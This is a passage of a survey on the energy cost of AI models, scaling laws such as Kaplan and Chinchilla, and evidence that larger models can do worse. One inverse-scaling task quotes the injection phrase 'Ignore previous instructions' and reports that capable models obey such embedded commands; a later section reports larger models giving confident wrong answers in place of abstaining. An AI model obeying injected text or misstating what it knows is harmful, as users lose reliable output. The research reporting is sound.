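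Google has published the most detailed measurement of a commercial service. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the power used by the machines that run the Gemini assistant and divided the energy by the number of prompts. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), about as much as a television uses in nine seconds. AI chips accounted for 0.14 Wh, their host computers for 0.06, and idle reserve machines and data-centre overhead for 0.02 each. Counting only the AI chips in Google's most efficient data centres, which is closer to how outside researchers measure, would have given 0.10 Wh.

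To find this median, Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind the assistant, ranked the models by that average, and took the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. They chose a median because a small share of prompts, some of them very long, use a disproportionate amount of energy. It describes a typical prompt well, but multiplying it by the number of prompts would underestimate total energy use.

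The carbon figure of 0.03 grams per prompt is based on 94 grams per kWh, Google's average after subtracting the clean energy it buys. The grids that supply Google averaged 345 grams per kWh, which would raise the figure to about 0.09 grams.

Mistral AI published much higher figures in July 2025. A 400-token answer from its assistant produced 1.14 grams of CO₂ equivalent and used 45 millilitres of water, compared with 0.26 millilitres for the Gemini prompt. According to Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* (2025), the consultancy's analysis for Mistral covered the model's whole life cycle, including hardware manufacturing. Google also included manufacturing in its carbon figure, so this can't be the main reason for the 38-fold gap in carbon. The main reason may be the model itself, since Mistral Large 2 applies all of its 123 billion parameters to every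 token, while Google credits its low figure partly to mixtures of experts and small distilled models. Differences in electricity, accounting and answer length probably contribute too.

Mistral also gave a total of 20,400 tonnes for the model's emissions up to January 2025. This figure is listed under training but includes 18 months of use, so it is not comparable with the 552 tonnes for GPT-3's training. TechSpot's *How much pollution does AI create?* reports that development and use caused 85.5 percent of the total. The total equals the emissions from about 18 billion answers of 400 tokens.

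A third source, Hugging Face's AI Energy Score, tests open models under identical conditions. It runs each model on Nvidia H100 GPUs and ranks the models by GPU energy use alone.

| Source | Included | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues | Chips, host computers, idle machines, cooling; manufacture for carbon | Training, outside networks, users' devices |
| Mistral AI, per answer | Added impact of one answer | Training, users' devices |
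| AI Energy Score | GPU while it answers | Host computers, idle machines, cooling, training, manufacture |

AI Energy Score's narrow boundary should make its figures low, but it also handles one request at a time, which makes them high. A commercial service processes many requests together, so it gets more work out of each chip. Elsworth and colleagues found measurements of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model ranging from about 0.3 to 1.7 Wh per prompt. ML.ENERGY, a University of Michigan project, groups requests much as a real service would. Its latest measurements, announced in February in The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Release* (2026), add reasoning models and Nvidia's newer B200 chips.

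### Bigger models and longer answers

Within one family, larger models use more energy, but the increase can be smaller than their parameter counts suggest. These are results from an earlier version of the AI Energy Score list, apparently for 1,000 queries each:

| Model | Parameters | Layers | GPU energy (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 82 million | 6 | 1.31 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 12 | 2.15 |
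| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 24 | 3.96 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 36 | 6.12 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 48 | 8.92 |
| SmolLM-135M | 135 million | 30 | 7.28 |
| SmolLM-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 24 | 7.64 |

GPT-2 XL has 12 times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2 and four times as many layers, but it uses only four times the energy. The two SmolLM models also differ in size by a factor of 12, yet they use nearly the same energy. Energy use here seems to depend more on depth than on size, probably because the layers run one after another and a single query leaves most of a large GPU unused. A deep, thin model therefore doesn't necessarily use little energy. With many queries at once, the GPU would be busier, and energy use should track the number of operations more closely.

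At larger sizes, even this test shows a clearer effect of parameter count. Llama 2 used 16.4 Wh with 7 billion parameters and 26.1 Wh with 13 billion. But Granite 4.0 H Tiny, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about a billion parameters per token, took 81.8 Wh. Its design may not suit the test's software or one-at-a-time requests.

The length of the answer can outweigh all of this. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, so a 1-billion-parameter model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning does as much arithmetic as a 50-billion-parameter model that answers in 200. Reasoning models do write at such length. AI Energy Score's list for them, from December 2025, includes these results:

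| Model | Parameters | GPU energy per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 547 Wh |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 1.8 billion | 1,479 Wh |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 9,462 Wh |
| SmolLM3-3B | 3 billion | 12,791 Wh |

The smallest of these used 21 times as much energy as the ordinary Llama with 13 billion parameters. SmolLM3 used more than Phi-4, which is almost five times its size. Fortune (2025) reported that reasoning raised consumption 30-fold on average across the models in the study. AllMind's *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff* lists some far larger increases, including from 50 to 7,626 Wh for a version of DeepSeek's R1 and from 18 to 9,462 Wh for Phi-4.

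These comparisons leave out the quality of the answers. A reasoning model may solve a problem that an ordinary model gets wrong on every attempt. But when a question doesn't need reasoning, turning reasoning off can save much more energy than switching to a smaller model.

### Do cheaper models reduce the total?

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures that Enlit World reported in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). That total includes services such as email and video as well as AI. In November 2026 the IEA projected that use would reach about 1,000 TWh by 2030. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, writes that AI is the main cause of the increase. If both projections start from 2025, emissions grow more slowly than electricity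 use because emissions per kWh fall by about a sixth.

Short text prompts can't account for most of the electricity that data centres use. A billion prompts a day at 0.24 Wh each would use 0.09 TWh a year, or about 0.02 percent of what data centres used in 2025. Even at 9.5 Wh each, the amount Phi-4 used per reasoning query, they would use only 3.5 TWh. Image and video generation, model training, long tasks run by AI agents and work unrelated to AI must use much more.

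Whether efficient models lower the total depends on how people respond. Economists call it a rebound when a saving makes something cheaper and people use more of it. Let e be the energy per request, and suppose the number of requests grows as e^(−ε) when e falls. Then:

total energy ∝ e · e^(−ε) = e^(1−ε)

Suppose a new model uses a quarter as much energy per request. If ε is 0.5, requests double and total energy use halves. If ε is 1.5, requests rise eightfold and total energy use doubles. The efficiency gain reduces total energy use only if ε is below 1.

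The best evidence for the optimistic view comes from the 2010s. Patterson and colleagues cite a study that found data centres' energy use had risen only 6 percent since 2010, while their computing capacity had grown by 550 percent. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), which Patterson also led, predicted a similar trend for training. It argued that using the best available models, chips and data centres had cut the emissions of one training task by a factor of 65 in two years.

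Since then, efficiency has kept improving, but total electricity use has still risen. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025. Better models contributed a factor of 23, and most of the rest came from keeping machines busier. They also mention that Google's electricity consumption kept growing from 2023 to 2024. These figures don't measure a rebound, because the two periods barely overlap and the company's total covers much more than Gemini. Growth alone wouldn't prove a rebound either, since demand for AI would probably have risen even if each answer had used as much energy as before.

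Reasoning models are a more convincing case, because developers have in effect used part of the efficiency gain to produce longer answers. Writing thousands of tokens before each answer is practical only because each token now takes so little electricity. At the average increase that Fortune reported, switching on reasoning would use up nearly all of a 33-fold saving, even if people asked no more questions.

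Patterson and colleagues conceded in 2021 that cheaper training might lead more people to train models and so raise energy use, but they thought this a better risk than staying with inefficient models. That is reasonable, since the extra models may be useful, but it doesn't mean that efficiency alone will reduce emissions. A company with a fixed number of survey answers to classify will use less electricity if it chooses a small encoder, because the number of answers doesn't depend on the cost of classifying them. A chatbot or a coding agent has no fixed workload, and on the evidence so far, a cheaper model is more likely to slow the growth in electricity use than to reverse it.

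## What scaling laws say in favour of larger models

Developers accept these costs because a language model's error falls predictably as the model grows. At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained decoders with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving the vocabulary table out of the count. For models with all the text they could use, the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, N:

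L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95, whatever the starting size. A similar law describes large models with a limited number of training tokens, D:

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

A reduction of 5 percent per doubling is small, but Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it shrinking over six orders of magnitude in model size. The improvement has to stop eventually, because nothing can predict text perfectly.

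Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how best to spend a fixed amount of training computation, C. They recommended that N grow as C^0.73 and D only as C^0.27, so that with ten times the computation, the model would be 5.4 times as large and trained on 1.9 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. They favoured larger models, even though the two exponents imply that doubling the text helps more than doubling the model, because larger models learn more from each token. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model needs fewer tokens and fewer training steps to reach a given loss.

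### Gopher against Chinchilla

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and came to a different conclusion. Their formula has separate terms for size and text:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. The looped-model and distillation laws described earlier extend this formula.

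DeepMind had already trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. For roughly the same computation, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Penalty for size, 406.4 / N^0.34 | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for text, 410.7 / D^0.28 | 0.251 | 0.163 |
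| Predicted loss | 1.993 | 1.937 |

Chinchilla loses 0.031 by being smaller and gains 0.088 from the extra text. Kaplan and colleagues also had a formula for size and text together, and it ranks the two models the other way round:

L = [(6.4 × 10¹³ / N)^0.738 + 1.8 × 10¹³ / D]^0.103

This gives 1.63 for Gopher and 1.69 for Chinchilla. (Only the order is comparable with the table, because the scale of the loss depends on how the software cuts text into tokens.)

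Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, scoring 67.6 percent to 60.0 on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and doing worse on only four of the 57 subjects. On the harder half of RACE it led by 82.3 to 71.6. Some of this lead came from an improved optimizer that Gopher hadn't used. A smaller experiment gives a cleaner comparison. For a training run of 10²¹ operations, Kaplan's law gives an optimal size of about 4.7 billion parameters, and Hoffmann's first method gives about 2.9 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model close to each size with the same batch size and learning rate, and the smaller one performed better.

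### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blame the learning rate schedule. Training software gradually lowers the learning rate towards the end of a run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model. A run stopped partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than a run planned for that length, so training on less text looked worse than it was.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes most of the difference between the two laws to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the vocabulary table, which holds most of the parameters in a very small model. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) lists a model with 5.2 million parameters that has only 0.3 million by Kaplan's count, and one with 902 million that has 826 million. The second model is 174 times as large as the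 first, but 2,500 times as large by Kaplan's count. Since many of the 2020 models were small, this distorted the estimate of how fast the best model size grows with compute.

The formula from 2022 had a fault of its own. At the research group Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training results from the colours of the dots in one of the paper's charts and fitted the formula again:

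L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting software stopped too early, and they also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which was enough to bias the predictions. Confidence intervals as narrow as theirs would have required about 600,000 training runs.

With the corrected constants, Chinchilla still has a lower predicted loss than Gopher (1.97 against 2.00), but the gap is half as large. The correction also makes size look more useful. Under the original formula, even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's text would have had a slightly higher loss than Chinchilla (1.941 against 1.937), but under the corrected one its loss would have been lower (1.95 against 1.97).

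Correcting the faulty fit did not change the practical advice. Two of the three methods Hoffmann and colleagues used gave a ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which they chose for Chinchilla. The third method, the faulty fit, implied about 70, but the corrected fit also gives about 20. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the model sizes in the 2022 paper were ambiguous by up to 15 percent, but the ratio stayed near 20 whichever sizes they used.

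### More parameters or a better balance?

For a fixed amount of text, the formula always predicts a lower loss for a model with more parameters. The corrected fit predicts a loss of 1.94 for a model of Gopher's size trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with 1.97 for Chinchilla, but the larger model would take four times as much computation to train.

If the computation is fixed, there is a best size. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so C = 6ND, and every extra parameter has to be paid for with less text. These are the corrected formula's predictions for models that all use as much computation as Chinchilla:

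| Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 billion | 22.4 trillion | 2.058 |
| 17.5 billion | 5.6 trillion | 1.994 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 |
| 280 billion | 350 billion | 1.992 |
| 1,120 billion | 88 billion | 2.056 |

The loss is lowest at about 73 billion parameters. Making the model four times larger or smaller raises the loss by only about 0.02, but a model of the right size could reach that higher loss with about half the computation.

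The best model size also grows with the amount of computation available. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend increasing parameters and text in equal proportion, so 100 times the computation calls for a model ten times as large and ten times as much text. They estimate that a trillion-parameter model becomes the best choice at about 220 times the computation used to train Gopher. The soundest argument for size from the scaling laws is therefore that anyone with much more computation available should use part of it for a larger model. It doesn't follow that the larger of two existing models is better, as Gopher shows.

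The estimates for very large budgets are uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable large models, and a slight curve in their data suggests the best model sizes may be smaller than predicted. Their experiments also made less than one full pass through the training data, so they don't cover cases where a developer runs out of new text.

### Models that many people use

A compute-optimal model is the cheapest to train for its quality, but someone then has to run it. In Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, the quantity to minimise is the total over the model's lifetime:

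total operations = 6 · N · D_train + 2 · N · D_use

D_use is the number of tokens the model will read and write for its users. A smaller N reduces both terms, but the model then needs more training text to reach the same loss.

Suppose a company wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects 2 trillion tokens of use. Running that model would take 2 × 13 billion × 2 trillion, or 5.2 × 10²², operations, compared with 2.8 × 10²² for a 7-billion-parameter model. Training the smaller model long enough to match the larger one offsets some of that saving, but Sardana and colleagues calculate a net saving of 1.7 × 10²² operations, or 17 percent of the total. To match a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model over 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model with 2.84 times the training text, which saves 28 percent. If use will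 be much lower than the number of training tokens, the compute-optimal size remains about right.

Developers have trained models well past the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens. For the version with 8 billion parameters, that is nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, over 90 times that ratio.

According to the formula, training on more text can make up for a model's small size only up to a point. With the corrected constants, a model with fewer than about 7 billion parameters could never reach Gopher's predicted loss, even with unlimited text, because its penalty for size alone would be too large. To look for such a limit, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters. The smallest kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the others up to the highest ratios tried, so any limit lies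 beyond those ratios. However, very long training improved the models less than shorter runs suggested it would. The 7-billion figure assumes text and training methods like those of 2022, and better ones would lower it.

### Training a large model and then compressing it

Another way to get a model that needs little compute to run is to train a large one and then compress it. In *Train Large, Then Compress*, Li, Wallace and colleagues (2020) pretrained versions of RoBERTa with 3 to 24 layers and widths of 256 to 1,536, and measured progress in hours rather than steps. The larger models took longer per step but reached a given error sooner because they needed far fewer steps. One reason is that a small model often leaves a GPU idle while data arrives from memory, so a larger model makes better use of the hardware.

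In translation, however, a model with vectors of length 2,048 learned more slowly per hour than one with vectors of length 1,024. The advantage of larger models also depended on the amount of text. When Li and colleagues cut their 3.4 billion words to 5 percent, the 24-layer model was no faster than the 12-layer one. At 1 percent, or about 34 million words, the largest models overfitted and did worse. Someone with little text to pretrain on therefore has less reason to start with a large model, which fits the results from pretraining on 5 million words.

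Li and colleagues then compressed models of different sizes that had all trained for 1,000,000 seconds (11.6 days). They stored the weights in fewer bits, set the smallest weights to zero, or did both. After fine-tuning on MNLI, a heavily compressed large model was more accurate than a lightly compressed small one at nearly every memory budget. Setting 30 to 40 percent of the weights to zero and storing the rest in 6 to 8 bits worked especially well.

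The large models were also further from finishing their training, which might have made them easy to compress. To check, Li and colleagues compressed the same models at several stages of pretraining. The loss of accuracy hardly depended on the stage but was much greater for smaller models, so size was the more likely cause.

This approach is a direct alternative to designs such as ALBERT and MobileBERT, since it offers a small memory footprint without a new architecture. Li and colleagues also tried sharing weights across layers, as ALBERT does, and found that it slowed learning. But they counted only the memory for the weights. Setting weights to zero doesn't make a model run faster on a phone unless the phone's software can skip the zeros, whereas MobileBERT's speed has been measured on a real phone.

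### Do efficient designs get better as they grow?

The laws so far describe ordinary transformers. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, tested whether other designs improve at the same rate. They trained ten designs at several sizes, over 100 models in all, for the same number of steps on the same text. Each model had an encoder and a decoder. These are some of the GLUE scores after fine-tuning:

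| Design | Small | Base | Large | Parameters (large) | Operations (large, relative to ordinary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 78.1 | 83.8 | 86.4 | 738 million | 1.00 |
| Evolved Transformer | 75.7 | 83.0 | 86.2 | 1,000 million | 1.44 |
| Universal Transformer | 76.8 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 283 million | 0.80 |
| Performer | 57.8 | 61.4 | 62.4 | 739 million | 0.96 |
| ALBERT | 73.7 | 69.0 | 62.9 | 34 million | 0.92 |

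In Tay and colleagues' experiments, ALBERT performed worse as it grew, even though its pretraining loss improved slightly, from 2.36 to 2.20. In Lan and colleagues' original experiments, by contrast, wider ALBERTs scored higher. Tay and colleagues' version shared one set of weights between the encoder and the decoder as well as across layers, which they think may partly explain the decline. Their result is therefore more a reason to be cautious about extreme sharing than a reason to doubt Lan and colleagues' encoder.

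The Universal Transformer did improve with size. Adding more passes through its layers didn't help, so Tay and colleagues made the feed-forward parts of the large version much wider. It then scored about the same as the ordinary base model, but with 2.4 times the operations and 27 percent more parameters. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had found that models of this type did slightly better than ordinary ones with the same number of parameters, but needed more computation.

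Performer gained only one point from the base to the large size, while the ordinary transformer gained 2.6. Performer's more efficient attention reduced operations by only 4 percent in these tests. It had looked competitive on most of Long Range Arena, but the models there were small and trained from scratch.

Some designs with similar scores changed places as size increased. At the smallest size, which the table leaves out, the Evolved Transformer was slightly ahead of the ordinary one (69.6 against 69.3), but at the next size up it was 2.4 points behind. A transformer with a modified feed-forward part led the ordinary one by 0.8 points at the base size and trailed it by 2.2 at the large size. Some of these reversals could be chance, and the training settings came from earlier work on ordinary transformers, which may have favoured that design. But the ordinary transformer gained more from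 added computation than any other design. Tay and colleagues advise against risking an expensive training run on a design that changes attention drastically, but say that designs suited to small budgets are good enough for people who don't need billions of parameters.

Later hybrids of efficient and full attention seem to do better than Performer. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) fits scaling laws to seven architectures and finds that the hybrids' loss stays very close to that of full attention. The hybrids differed widely on long texts after a little training, but the gaps shrank with more training. But the paper's predictions are for models of about half a billion parameters, so they can't rule out the problems MiniMax reported at a much larger scale.

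#### Shape matters after fine-tuning

Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer's shape hardly affected its pretraining loss. A model with 6 layers of width 4,288 reached a loss within 3 percent of that of a model with 48 layers of width 1,600. *Scale Efficiently* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) confirmed this for pretraining with over 200 models, but found that shape mattered a good deal after fine-tuning. For example, a 12-layer model with very wide feed-forward parts had a better pretraining loss than a narrower 32-layer model, but scored 76.5 on SuperGLUE compared with 79.9 for the narrower model.

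"Scale Efficiently" recommends making models deeper and narrower than usual. Its redesigned models matched the quality of T5-base, a standard model with 220 million parameters, while using half as many parameters and training 40 percent faster. Parameter count alone is therefore an incomplete guide to quality, even among models with the same basic design. But the changes that helped most at one size often differed from those that helped most at another, so a shape that works well in a small trial may be a poor choice for a larger model.

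### Why a win at 100 million parameters may not last

Two designs can improve at different rates. Suppose that at 100 million parameters an ordinary model's loss is 0.80 above the floor, and that a new design's is 5 percent lower, at 0.76. If the ordinary model's excess loss falls as N^(−0.35) and the new design's as N^(−0.30), then at 10 billion parameters:

- ordinary model: 0.80 × 100^(−0.35) = 0.160
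- new design: 0.76 × 100^(−0.30) = 0.191

The new design is now 20 percent worse. The lines cross at about 280 million parameters, so a researcher who tested only models of 100 and 200 million would have found the new design better at both sizes.

The same effect can hide a good idea's benefit in small models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded them. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By contrast, a group of common changes to the transformer since 2017 had about the same small benefit at every size tested. All of these models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so any figure for today's sizes is an extrapolation.

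An efficient design can also solve a problem that only small models have. ALBERT's shorter vocabulary vectors remove 18 percent of BERT-base's parameters but would remove less than half a percent of GPT-3's, because the vocabulary table is a much smaller share of a large model. ELECTRA's lead over BERT also narrowed as the models grew.

Researchers can reduce the risk by training each design at several sizes and comparing the trends, but there is still a limit to the sizes they can test. *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025), which adds a model's shape and running cost to the scaling law, tested only models smaller than 7 billion parameters and gives no law for mixtures of experts. Many of the leading open models are mixtures of experts with far more than 7 billion parameters.

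### What the best models of 2026 can tell us

The most capable models still come from the companies with the largest budgets. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published later that month, places OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2.

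This is to be expected if scale matters, but these companies seldom publish parameter counts. Their money also pays for more training text, longer reinforcement learning and many more experiments, which could all improve a model without making it larger. Gundlach and colleagues add that better methods may also favour rich developers. In their extrapolation, 88 percent of the efficiency gains they could account for up to 2023 (on a logarithmic scale) came from two changes whose benefit grows with computation: the move from LSTMs to transformers, and the better balance between model size and training text that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. They also note that nobody outside the companies knows how many of them adopted that balance. The rankings are therefore good evidence that large budgets help, but they don't show how much of a leading model's advantage comes from its parameter count.

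## Evidence and arguments against equating size with quality

"Bigger is not always better" can mean that a larger model sometimes does worse than a smaller one, that a smaller model can do just as well, or that the gain from size is not worth the cost. These claims need different evidence. A single task on which a larger model does worse than a smaller one is enough to establish the first claim, but it is little help in choosing a model for other tasks.

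### Tasks on which larger models do worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report that the contest drew 99 entries, of which 11 won a prize. They tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and by "larger" they mean trained with more computation, whether through more parameters or more text. These are five of the winning tasks:

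| Task | Example | Mistake that larger models make | Suspected cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | End "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" | "fonder" | Memorised text outweighs the instruction |
| Redefine | π is now 462; give its first digit | 3 | The same |
| Negated questions | What is a beagle not: a dog or a pigeon? | A dog | An easier task gets in the way |
| Significant figures | Round 93,786.33378597 to two significant digits | 93,786.33 | The same |
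| Hindsight Neglect | Was it wise to take a bad bet that happened to win? | Yes | In all the worked examples, good bets won and bad bets lost |

People agreed with the expected answers to these questions at least 98 percent of the time, but small models do poorly on most of them too. On the negated questions, small models get about half right by guessing. Larger models link "beagle" to "dog" but fail to account for the "not", so they score below chance. Another winning task tests whether a conclusion follows logically, but the correct answer is "yes" in every example, so a small model that always answers "yes" gets full marks without any logic. Inverse scaling of this kind reveals a flaw in large models, but it is not a reason to use small ones.

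McKenzie and colleagues awarded only the lowest class of prize, because no entry showed convincingly enough that the failure it demonstrated would matter in the real world.

Several of the trends also reversed when the models grew further. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version has 540 billion parameters and used almost five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. Scores still fell steadily with size on only four tasks. On six they fell and then rose again, forming a U shape, and on one they improved throughout. Scores on the negated questions, for example, might recover because a model that can handle both the fact and the "not" should get nearly everything right, though Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative.

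Adding one worked example to the prompt made the four remaining trends U-shaped or flat. But the largest model can still do poorly when the curve is U-shaped. On several tasks, PaLM's largest version scored no better than its smallest. GPT-4 was almost perfect on the logic task but did worse than every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap.

On one task, by contrast, models improved up to about 10²¹ training operations and then got worse. The task asks a model to repeat or capitalise some text and to ignore any commands in it, such as "Ignore previous instructions". Models trained beyond that point did worse because they had become good enough at following instructions to obey the commands in the text.

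### Do newer models still show this?

Smaller models do beat larger ones on particular tasks. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 open models that read images, from four families, ranging from 1 to 241 billion parameters. The largest model in a family usually had the best or nearly the best overall score. But on the benchmarks' subtasks, the smaller model of a pair answered at least five more questions correctly in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6 percent.

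Many of those 375 wins could be luck. Only 133, about 1.3 percent of all the comparisons, pass the usual test of statistical significance, and chance alone could produce up to 5 percent if the models in each pair were equally good. The largest gaps are too big to be luck. On a set of jigsaw puzzles, Qwen3-VL scored 84 percent with 4 billion parameters and 62 percent with 32 billion, and a 4-billion-parameter Molmo 2 beat the 8-billion version by a similar margin. The results show that a larger model can be the worse choice, but they do not show that size is the cause, because models in the same family can also differ in training data and other respects.

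*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that small text models beat large ones on 3.9 to 11.3 percent of the problems in each of several benchmarks. It also reports that the small models' average advantage on those problems is very large, but that average means little because it includes only problems on which small models won.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested forecasting by giving models the first 60 steps of a simulated epidemic, as unlabelled numbers, and asking for a range of forecasts up to 210 steps ahead. Infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure brought them down. Models with higher general capability scores made worse forecasts (a correlation of −0.62 across 27 models). When the series grew in a straight line before a similar crash, the more capable models did better (+0.61).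 The more capable models recognised exponential growth and raised the top of their forecast range to follow it, so they were much further off when the growth stopped.

To separate size from capability, Merrill and colleagues also compared the 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The larger model made bigger errors on the epidemics that ended in a crash. Training the models to follow instructions increased the errors further, especially in the larger model. The effect also appeared in real data on measles, house prices and hyperinflation, but not in data on influenza.

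How much this matters depends on the scoring and the prompt. Merrill and colleagues used a score that penalises a forecast by its distance from the outcome, so predicting ten million cases instead of a thousand incurs a huge penalty. The penalty is capped for yes-or-no questions about whether a value will pass a threshold, and the more capable models scored better again on such questions about a simulated strategy game. Naming the country and start date in the prompt also reversed the trend for COVID-19, but naming the subject had no effect for hyperinflation. The models scored between 114 and 155 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, well below the 174 of the best model of November 2026, and that model may behave differently.

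Longer reasoning, like greater size, can make models less accurate on some tasks. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found that it did little harm on the prize-winning tasks but lowered accuracy on new ones they built. In one, the model has to say how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, but the question also contains irrelevant mathematics. With five such distractions, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 fell from 70 percent in its shortest answers to 30 percent in its longest. The model chose how long to reason in that test, so confusion may have caused the long answers rather than resulted from them. When the researchers set the length, R1 showed no such drop, but Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to between 85 and 90 percent as it reasoned for longer.

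### Wrong answers in place of no answer

A model can also become more accurate and less reliable at the same time. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks such as reformatting text. It sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and "avoidant", which covers everything that doesn't answer the question.

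Larger models gave more correct answers, but not fewer wrong ones. Among models without instruction training, the number of wrong answers rose considerably. When a larger model couldn't answer correctly, it was more likely to give a wrong answer than none. Users could not count on a right answer at any level of difficulty, except from GPT-4 on some of the science questions. People asked to check the outputs often accepted wrong answers as correct.

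The main measure in this argument is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong and avoidant ones together. It can rise even while a model's answers become more trustworthy. Suppose two models face the same 100 questions:

| | Correct | No answer | Wrong | Wrong, out of those not correct | Wrong, out of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 20 | 50 | 30 | 38% | 60% |
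| Larger model | 60 | 5 | 35 | 88% | 37% |

The larger model is far worse by Zhou and colleagues' measure. But when it gives an answer, that answer is right 63 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the smaller model. Which model is more reliable depends on whether a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

The early models were not abstaining out of caution. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that those without instruction training often produced text that could not be read as an answer. Instruction training sharply reduced avoidance even when model size stayed the same, so much of the change comes from teaching models to be helpful.

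In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), outside experts also objected that the models studied dated from 2023 or earlier and did not include o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid tried some of the prompts on a preview of o1 and saw a significant improvement. Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia doubted that many people use language models for anagrams or sums. Zhou and colleagues responded to the objection about older models with dozens of examples of the same faults in o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1. Haya Coll's trials and these examples are too limited to show how common the faults were in those models.

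Better evidence came in late 2025, when *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 difficult factual questions and told them to answer only if they were confident. GPT-5, with reasoning set to high, got 39 percent right and gave wrong answers to 81 percent of the rest. Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model in its family, got 16 percent right and gave wrong answers to 26 percent of the rest. Leaving aside partly correct answers, 44 percent of the answers GPT-5 gave were right, compared with 42 percent of Haiku's, so Haiku's answers were almost as trustworthy even though it got fewer than half as many questions right. Claude Opus 4.1 got 36 percent right and had the best balance of right over wrong answers, so a model that knows a lot can also be fairly cautious.

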